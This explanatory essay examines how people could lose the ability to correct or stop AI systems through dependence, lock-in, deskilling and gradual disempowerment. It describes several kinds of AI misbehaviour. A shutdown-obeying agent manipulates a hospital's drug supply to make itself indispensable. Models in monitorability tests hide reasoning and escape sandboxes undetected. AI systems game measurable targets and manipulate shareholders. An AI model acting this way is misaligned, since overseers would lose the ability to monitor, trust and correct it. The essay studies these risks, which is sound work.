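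Obedience doesn't fully solve the problem. *Human Control* (2023) formally describes an agent that always obeys orders to shut down and also ensures that its operator is *vigilant*, meaning that the operator gives the order whenever letting the agent continue would do more harm than good. Such an agent can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an AI that manages a hospital's drug supply might obey every order to stop but arrange the supply so that no sensible doctor would give one. *Human Control* notes that such manipulation must bring real benefits, or a vigilant operator would shut the agent down. This gives the operator some protection, though the operator might have preferred the benefits without the manipulation.

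### Aguirre's case against controlling superintelligence

In a later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that people could not control superintelligent systems at all. He says meaningful human control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. People need the first ability to notice problems and the other four to put their decisions into effect. The list is demanding, and a system could fail one requirement but meet the rest. For instance, people might be able to shut down a system they didn't understand.

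Aguirre's first argument is that control is adversarial. People trying to control a superintelligence would be in a contest with something faster and more strategic than they are, and no restrictions they started with would prevent them from losing. This assumes that the system opposes them, but the second argument does not. Even if the system shared their aims perfectly, people would be so far behind it in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless. The third argument is that the conditions in which companies develop AI would undermine even good methods of control. These conditions include competition, the economic pressure to delegate, and the chance that systems spread on their own.

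To illustrate the second argument, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. In what feels to the executive like one working day, the company goes through ten working weeks. A problem that comes up in the morning will have been settled or become a crisis before lunch. The executive could still issue orders, but most would address conditions that had already changed.

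The analogy makes a stronger case for losing the ability to correct AI than for losing control in general. Executives already direct staff who know far more than they do about engineering or tax law. A slow executive with loyal staff might set a broad aim, such as making cheap and safe cars, and see it achieved. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of goals at a particular level, so this would still count as control. But the executive would struggle to find out that the staff had misunderstood the aim, and would have lost most of the means to correct them, even if everybody in the company meant well.

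Aguirre concludes that superintelligence would "absorb power" and that whoever built it first would not control it for long. But he accepts that engineers might be able to keep control by building systems that they verify mathematically and make more capable only gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice, so his conclusion is about what will happen if developers carry on as they are.

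*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a more absolute claim, that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. It supports this partly by arguing that nobody can prove certain kinds of system safe in every case. That may be true, but nobody can prove it of aircraft or surgeons either. The lack of proof doesn't establish how often control would fail, or how much more often it would fail as the ability gap widened.

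### What the UK institute measured

Some evidence about a widening gap comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitoring therefore belongs to the first step of correction. Developers now commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading the actions it takes, the reasoning it writes down while planning them, or both. An AI monitor can read as fast as an AI agent can write, so this deals with the speed and number of agents, but it depends on the agent leaving evidence to read.

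*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to explain how that evidence might become less useful unless somebody intervened. AISI then tracked this in its tests of new models and published the results in December as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

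One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. If a model can do more without writing, monitoring its written reasoning may reveal less of what matters. In another test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

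AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. But AISI used a version with its safeguards off, and even then the model refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The newest model AISI tested scored 32%, between the earlier models and Mythos 5.2. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

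Developers have found similar trends. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The researchers call these imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

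These results support the second premise for one important kind of checking. But they come from a few models over a short period, and much of what they measure is what a model can do when told to, not what it will do unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself, but better monitors or different training might reverse it.

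### Does intelligence bring power?

Some critics accept that AI systems may become much more intelligent than people but doubt that this would give them much power. A chess program can beat any human player but has no influence over the club that owns it. For decades, companies have used software that calculates, searches and plans routes better than any employee, and the software has not taken over any of these companies. These programs are narrow and have no goals outside their task, but explaining their lack of power this way concedes that being better at a task is not enough to give a system power.

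Those who think intelligence does bring power often appeal to history. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, argues that when a much smarter and better organised agent arrives somewhere, it usually rebuilds the place for its own purposes, and those already there can't undo the result. In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, for example, Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521.

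But the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had steel and horses, smallpox killed a large part of the population, and tens of thousands of local people fought on their side to be rid of Aztec rule. The case shows that a small group with the right advantages can win very quickly, but it is little evidence on whether intelligence alone would be one of those advantages. The more relevant point may be that Cortés got most of his army by persuading people who had their own reasons to help, since an AI system might find such people too.

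Conquest is also only one possible result. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that when powerful agents meet, they often settle into an arrangement where neither subjugates the other. This requires both sides to be powerful, so it would be less comforting if people had already lost most of their bargaining power.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that superior intelligence would help least with long-term planning, the skill that takeover scenarios most depend on. The further ahead anyone plans, the more the outcome depends on unforeseeable events, so extra intelligence should help less and less. People could also use AI tools that do short tasks to help with their own plans. This seems right about schemes that take decades, but hiding a mistake until an audit is over takes much less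 foresight.

Luuk (2026) develops the objection in most detail in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk argues that intelligence has large effects only when combined with knowledge and *control*, meaning the set of actions a system is able and permitted to take. Archimedes was perhaps as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematical notation, astronomical records and experiments on light that came later. A superintelligence would also have to wait for experiments, many of which take months or years however clever the experimenter is.

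Luuk models this with an agent that tests one hypothesis after another. With probability β it picks a productive one, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. Its chance of a productive test is β + (1 − β)r. If r is 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first progresses about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises toward a limit of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

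That limit depends on the values chosen. Nobody has measured β for people or for superintelligences, and in one of Luuk's simulations the able agent's advantage over one that chose almost at random reached 82 times. The stronger result is that greater ability does not shorten the tests themselves. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were fast, and 902 when they were a hundred times slower, as physical experiments might be. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems, and it leaves out discovery by reasoning alone.

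In the simulation, compulsory approvals also cut the able agent's advantage in a digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The approvals slowed this agent proportionately more because it wasted little time elsewhere. Luuk therefore recommends separate approvals and physical keys for critical actions. He accepts that these do little where a system can act entirely through software before anyone responds, and that companies have a commercial reason to remove approvals that slow them down.

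All this counts against stories in which a machine thinks for a week and then conquers the world with new inventions, but much less against the premise about checking. A purchasing agent doesn't need a laboratory to write a contract with a flaw its manager can't find. If the manager has to approve contracts they can't understand, p in the off-switch game moves towards one half, and the approval adds a delay but hardly any information.

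## How dependence raises the cost of stopping an AI system

The argument's third premise is that essential functions come to depend on AI systems. People who find a serious fault in one of these systems might then leave it running anyway, as the delivery firm might with its scheduler.

### Use, dependence and lock-in

A hospital depends on an AI system if it has let most of its radiologists go and relies on the system to read its scans. Withdrawing the system would interrupt treatment, and new radiologists take years to train. Someone who asks a chatbot to word their birthday cards uses AI without depending on it, because they could write the cards themselves. *Lock-in* occurs when people stay with a system they wouldn't choose if they were starting over, because switching would be too expensive or disruptive. The hospital is locked in if a rival system is better but the hospital's records,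 scanners and staff training all fit the old one.

A hospital could depend on AI without being locked in to any supplier, for instance if three companies sold equally good systems and it could switch between them in an afternoon. A person with twenty years of photographs in an app they dislike, by contrast, is locked in even though they could live without it. Being able to switch suppliers makes it much easier to correct a fault in one company's product, but it doesn't help with a fault that every supplier's product has.

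In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose half of all hospitals prefer system A and half prefer system B, each by 5 points. Every hospital that already uses a system makes it worth 1 point more to the next buyer, because there are more trained staff to hire and more compatible equipment. The hospitals buy one at a time, in random order. Once A is more than 5 hospitals ahead, even hospitals that prefer B do better with A, so every later buyer chooses it. One system always gets that far ahead eventually, and a run of early buyers can determine which one. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, notes that the winner can be the inferior product.

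The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers became essential to institutions that had reshaped themselves around them. Computers can't have been essential at the start, because American government and business had already run enormous operations without them. An office overwhelmed by paperwork might have divided up its work differently or simplified its rules, but the computer spared it the trouble. Some years later, the office could not have gone back to working without the computer, though few people would want it to.

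David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else relies on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve this, so he recommended decisions that would be easy to reverse if they turned out to be wrong. He called such decisions corrigible, a word AI researchers later used for machines. If he was right, keeping a doubtful technology easy to stop matters more than stopping it early.

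### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose an AI system might cause a disaster with a loss of L, and that stopping the system would certainly prevent it at a cost of C. If p is the probability of the disaster, stopping is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000. In an early year, stopping the system costs 10, so stopping is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1%. Some years later, when more people rely on the system, stopping costs 200, so the probability has to be above 20%.

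Now suppose engineers find signs of a fault and put the probability of disaster at 15%. In the early year, the operators should stop the system at once. In the later year, they should let it run, because an expected loss of 150 is smaller than a certain loss of 200. But people in the later year are much worse off, because they face an expected loss of 150 from a danger that they could once have removed by accepting a loss of 10.

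As dependence on an AI system grows, the people who could stop it also need far better evidence before they act. An engineer who once had to show that the danger was more than one in a hundred now has to show that it is more than one in five. If AI systems become harder to monitor over the same years, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest, engineers will have to meet that higher standard with worse evidence.

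This result assumes the possible loss stays at 1,000. But a system that more people rely on can usually do more damage, and if the possible loss rose to 20,000, the threshold would return to 1%. So dependence makes stopping harder to justify only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the possible loss. That seems likely if a system's main danger is fixed, such as leaking a set of medical records, but not if the system could do more harm with every new job it took on.

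The stopping cost of 200 also has two parts. One is the benefit people get from the system, which they would lose even if they could go straight back to their old way of working. The other comes from no longer having that old way to go back to. If the benefit is 120, stopping would leave people 80 worse off than if they had never adopted the system. Good planning can reduce the 80, but nobody should want to reduce the 120 by making the system less useful.

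Operators often have milder options, such as restricting the system instead of stopping it. If the chance of disaster is 2%, spending 200 to stop the system isn't worthwhile, but a restriction that cost 5 and halved the danger would save 10. Restrictions help only if somebody understands the fault well enough to know what to restrict.

### Competition and the pressure to delegate

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, that competition prevents people from keeping AI systems easy to switch off, despite the danger. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to rivals whose AI systems decide faster. As these systems speed up the market, the firm needs more of them just to keep up. The systems write emails at first, but eventually they run supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. By then people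 have lost the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would take away their livelihoods.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect armed forces to find AI hard to give up, because a country that removed it from its military would be outmatched. In this account, nobody intends to give up control, but each step toward dependence saves time or money. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states could sabotage one another's AI projects fairly easily, so the obstacle to stopping isn't technical.

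Hila models part of this process as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two insurers might use AI to assess claims and pay staff to check the results, with each earning 10. If one dismisses its checkers, it can cut its prices and earn 12, while the other earns 5. If both do so, prices fall, mistakes accumulate, customers lose trust in both companies, and each earns 8. Whatever its rival does, an insurer earns more without checkers (12 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 5), so both dismiss them and earn 8 each instead of 10.

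Hila argues that shared standards and institutional rules can prevent this outcome. In the example, a fine of 4 for having no checkers would be enough, because an insurer that broke the rule would earn 8 when it could have earned 10 by obeying, or 4 when it could have earned 5. Governments often impose such rules. Haulage firms could save money by letting drivers go without sleep, but the law limits driving hours for all of them, so no firm loses business by obeying. *Superintelligence Strategy* overstates how inevitable the slide into dependence is for companies under one government. Its argument is stronger for rival armies, because no regulator can fine them both.

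### Two attempts at withdrawal

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

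The chairs apply Collingridge's reasoning to AI, since they want to act before removal becomes expensive. But "years" is their forecast, and they also want to build up American competitors to the Chinese models. Companies like the Chinese models partly because they are easy to customise. That could support the forecast, because a company that switched models might have to customise the new one. But this would be lock-in to particular products, and companies that switched could still use AI.

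In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had grown fond of its manner. Their opposition was enough to make OpenAI restore the model for paying customers within days, even though no essential service had stopped and a newer model was available.

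OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after most users had moved to newer models. In this case, stopping the model became easier over time because users gradually found a replacement they were happy with. The retirement was also a product decision. If OpenAI had believed that GPT-4o was about to cause a disaster, it would presumably have given much less weight to complaints from the model's fans.

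### Do people lose the skills they would need?

*Deskilling*, the decline of a human skill because a machine now does the work, would make stopping an AI system more disruptive, because nobody would be able to take the work back. It would also make the system's faults harder to notice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

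*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres then used the tool on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

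Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres.

This comparison is between two periods, so choosing days at random doesn't rule out other causes. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The same doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points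 out that there was no statistically significant fall in the number of adenomas per patient or the detection of advanced growths, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the number of adenomas per patient did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and a study of this size could have missed a real decline.

Even if the tool caused the drop, the doctors may have become used to its help and paid less attention without it, rather than lost any skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that before-and-after studies can't separate lost skill from reduced effort or a different mix of patients. It proposes a trial in which teams receive a tool in random order and a random selection of them get extra training. If the training prevented the decline, lost practice would be the likely cause. The cause affects how hard it would be to stop using the tool, because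 doctors can start paying attention again much faster than they can relearn a skill.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

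| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before having it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian measure is cruder, and some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with a small lasting decline, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish study found.

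The evidence in medicine is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI in only one study, the Polish one.

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. They came from about fifty classes at a school in Turkey, and the experiment took up four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group practised with only their textbook and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints and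 withheld the answers. All the students then took a test without AI.

Bastani and colleagues found that during practice sessions, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students. Students with GPT Base tended to rely on it, asking it for answers.

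The experiment is relevant to the people who will replace today's experts. It doesn't show that experts forget, because these students hadn't lost anything they once knew. If the delivery firm's dispatchers retire and its trainees have only ever copied the scheduler's answers, the firm can't recover the skill by switching the scheduler off. The GPT Tutor result suggests that a different design can prevent most of this harm, though students who used it did very well in practice but no better than the others on the test.

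A similar problem may affect the people who check AI's work. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster. They would need those skills to find a fault in a program that an AI system wrote.

Both experiments were short. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Stromberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a longer period in secondary schools in one Chinese county. *The 50 Percent Problem* reports that the study had data on about 27,000 students, that around half of them came to hand all their homework to AI between 2023 and 2025, and that these students' learning suffered over time. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because the students chose how to use AI, and those who stopped doing their homework might have fallen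 behind anyway.

### A model of collapsing skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that people's skills could collapse suddenly once AI gets good enough. In their model, H is human capability, from 0 to 1. D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. The first equation gives the rate at which human capability changes:

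dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of the work they still do, 1 − D. They learn faster the more they already know (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach full capability (1 − H). The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows people who have lost all their capability to start learning again. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation.

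Suppose α and β are both 0.05 and people start with a capability of 0.8. If they delegate a tenth of the work, they gain about 0.007 per unit of time from practice and lose 0.004 by forgetting, so their capability rises. If they delegate half, they gain only 0.004 and lose 0.02, so it falls.

The second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ measures how strongly they respond to that gap. They also copy one another. D̄ is the average amount people delegate, and δ measures the strength of social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches the last few people.

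Each equation drives the other. People who delegate get worse at the work, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with the AI out of action 5% of the time. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, human capability stayed above 0.80. Above that, it fell steeply:

| AI capability | Human capability at the end |
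|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85. They place real systems on this scale by dividing a model's score on each of four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by an expert's score and averaging the results. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If both the threshold and the measure were right, people would have been working with AI above the threshold for more than three years, and many professionals should by now be losing most of their skill. The studies of doctors and students found much smaller effects or none.

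A defender could reply that exam scores exaggerate what a model can do in a real job, or that the collapse has started and will take longer. Park and colleagues call their scores upper bounds and the threshold a hypothesis derived from their model. They also note that a more sceptical estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its average to 0.83, just under the threshold. But the threshold isn't much use for deciding when to act if one disputed exam can move a system across it.

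The threshold may also depend partly on how the simulation begins. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so any AI above that level is more capable than most of them from the first step. In the equations, people who start with full capability and delegate nothing are in a stable state for any AI capability below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the simulation's lower threshold to random fluctuations that push people out of that state, but they also report that the same settings can lead to different outcomes from different starting points.

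The model's inputs are weak too. Park and colleagues took one of their forgetting rates, 0.02 a week, from the Polish colonoscopy study. One gets that figure by assuming that the doctors forgot steadily for 12 weeks and relearned nothing, yet they did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in that period. The model fits 15 countries' school mathematics scores from 2003 to 2022 quite well when the spread of the internet is used in place of AI. As Park and colleagues accept, this shows only that the scores are consistent with the model, since many other things affect scores.

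Park and colleagues' most alarming claim is that the loss of skill would be practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They say in one place that getting from no capability to one half would take about 2,000 units of time, but elsewhere they give a recovery time of about 78. Solving the first equation with their values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and no delegation) gives about 92, which is less than half the length of the simulation, because people learn faster as their skill returns. So the model doesn't support the claim about centuries. It does imply that people would have to do all the work themselves throughout that time, badly at first, and the stopping cost might well deter them from trying.

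### The comparison with electricity

Societies have depended on electricity for about a century, and hardly anyone thinks they have lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with power grids, which nobody could switch off without immense disruption. But engineers very rarely need to switch off a whole grid. They can shut one power station for repairs while the others keep running, and most faults are obvious because the lights go out. People can also correct many faults in AI systems without stopping them. A company whose chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours, for example, can fix it in a few minutes.

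The harm from shutting a system down matters when people can't find the fault or can't trust the repair, which may happen more often with AI than with a power grid. People also keep the skills to run a grid, whereas AI systems could take over the engineers' work. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' model, calculators are safe however good they are, because they replace only arithmetic.

The history of electricity also gives some reason for concern. Burning coal to generate it warms the climate, yet decades after scientists established this, coal still supplies about a third of the world's electricity. Most governments agree that this needs correcting and know how to do it, but dependence on coal and the interests of those who profit from it have made correction very slow.

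### Replacing one AI system with another

One strong reply is that a hospital that loses confidence in its scan-reading system may be able to buy another company's system instead of going back to human radiologists. Suppose again that a disaster would cost 1,000 and has a 5% probability, for an expected loss of 50. Stopping outright costs 200, far more than the expected loss, but switching suppliers costs only 10. Switching is worthwhile if it removes more than a fifth of the danger, so the hospital should switch even if there is a 75% chance that the new system has the same fault.

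The reply is weaker if switching systems is slow, as the House chairs expect it to be with the Chinese models. It also fails if the new system is almost certain to have the same fault, perhaps because both companies trained on the same flawed data. And a replacement leaves the hospital just as dependent on AI, so it won't help if no one there can tell a good reading from a bad one.

### Paying to keep the option of stopping

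People can also prepare to manage without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recommend staff who retain their expertise, tested plans for the changeover, and independent fallback systems. A hospital's backup, for example, is of little use if it relies on the same data centre as the system it is meant to replace.

Such preparations can be worth a lot. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000, and a fallback that costs 5 a year to maintain reduces the cost of stopping the system from 200 to 50. Stopping is then worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 5%, instead of 20%. If people discover that the probability is 15%, those without a fallback keep the system running and face an expected loss of 150, while those with one stop it and lose 50. The fallback saves them 100, so it pays for itself if there is at least a 5% chance each year of such a discovery.

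A private firm may still decide against keeping a fallback. If most of the loss from a disaster would fall on other people, the firm pays the full cost of 5 but gets only a small part of the benefit, and competitors that pay nothing can undercut it. Fallbacks therefore probably need a rule like the one for the insurers' checkers.

How much practice people need is less clear. In simulations with an AI capability of 0.90, Park and colleagues found that making people do 20% of their work without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full capability. Doing 40% of the work without AI raised it to 0.528. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. They may have been losing skill, which would mean that practice protects people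 less than one might hope, or they may only have been paying less attention, in which case they may still have been able to take the work back.

Organisations can find out whether their staff can still work without an AI system by testing them under realistic conditions. The US aviation regulator already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Similarly, a delivery firm could have its dispatchers plan deliveries without the AI scheduler one Friday a month to check whether they still can.

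## How losses of influence in the economy, government and culture could feed each other

A firm that can't operate without an AI system still has to obey the law, and regulators, courts and customers can press its managers to fix the system's faults. Writers on gradual disempowerment argue that people could also lose influence over governments, markets and culture, even if no AI system ever sought power.

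### Christiano's slow failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this in *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would give him the kind of society he wants is much harder, because trial and error can't settle it. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how easily people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

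Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first the number falls because there is less crime. Later, the easiest way to reduce it further may be to discourage people from reporting crimes. For a while, officials spot such tricks and choose better measures. Eventually that job becomes too complicated for them, and they give it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable.

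Shareholders in Christiano's story still own companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has had an effect. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", in contrast to a "bang" in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and human control suddenly breaks down. The whimper can happen without AI systems seeking power, but only if they pursue something other than what people want. Christiano attributes both endings to a failure to build systems that try to do what their operators intend.

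### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if each AI system did the job its operator gave it. They make six claims:

1. Large institutions such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions need human labour and thought.
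3. If institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. Institutions affect one another, so losing influence over one can mean losing influence over the rest.
6. If these losses grow together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

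The second claim's distinction between explicit and implicit influence is central to the paper. Suppose a government wants to fight an unpopular war. Citizens can vote the government out, which is explicit influence. The government also needs them to pay taxes, make shells and serve in the army, so even a dictator has reason not to provoke them too far. Kulveit and colleagues call this influence implicit, and think people underrate it because no society has ever been without it. A government with automated factories and weapons could still hold elections, but it would have less to lose by ignoring the results.

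The sixth claim is the largest step in the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that for disempowerment to be permanent, people must have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Dependence, or even an interruption of human control, isn't enough. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think recovery would be hard, but the claim requires it to be practically impossible.

### An economy that no longer needs workers

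According to figures used by Kulveit and colleagues, pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People therefore do much of the economy's work and choose most of what it produces. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. If AI systems did all the economy's work, the customer would have no wages to spend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites several economic studies that predict a steep fall in labour's share of income once machines can do every valuable task better than people.

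The two percentages measure different things, though. People also spend money from dividends, pensions and benefits, so they could still do most of the spending after wages disappeared if they got the money some other way.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss, one of which is *relative* disempowerment, where people remain well off but direct a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose consumers spend 70 in an economy of 100, which then grows to 1,000 while their spending doubles to 140. They are twice as rich but direct 14% of the economy instead of 70%. Much of the rest might go into computing for purposes that nobody chose.

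In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If AI companies' demand made land and energy five times as expensive, the consumers' 140 would buy only as much land or energy as 28 did before. Entertainment might be nearly free at the same time. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because most people's lives would be improving, but it might leave them too weak to prevent absolute disempowerment.

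### A state that no longer needs citizens

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and which became democracies after two generations. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders to act against protesters, who often include their relatives. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove that check and make it much harder for anyone to organise a revolt.

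*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a study of why capitalism survives its crises, models the threat of revolt as a game. An elite concedes just enough to everyone else to make revolt not worth the trouble, so the threat constantly affects what the elite does even though nobody carries it out. The study cites evidence that European countries from 1820 to 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution looked more likely. The model isn't about AI, but it implies that if automated security forces made revolt hopeless, the elite in the game would have no reason to concede anything. Real elites may have other motives, including a belief in democracy.

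A relatively disempowered public might enjoy less crime and better services while politicians relied on AI systems to decide which laws to pass and how to word them. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat citizens, who might be unable to understand the laws they had to obey, as a nuisance or a threat.

### A culture that no longer needs believers

Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas and customs as competing to spread. Those that harm their followers have had a natural limit, because they need living people to pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed its human followers.

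A harmless early case may be Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users shared got into the training data of later models, and models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

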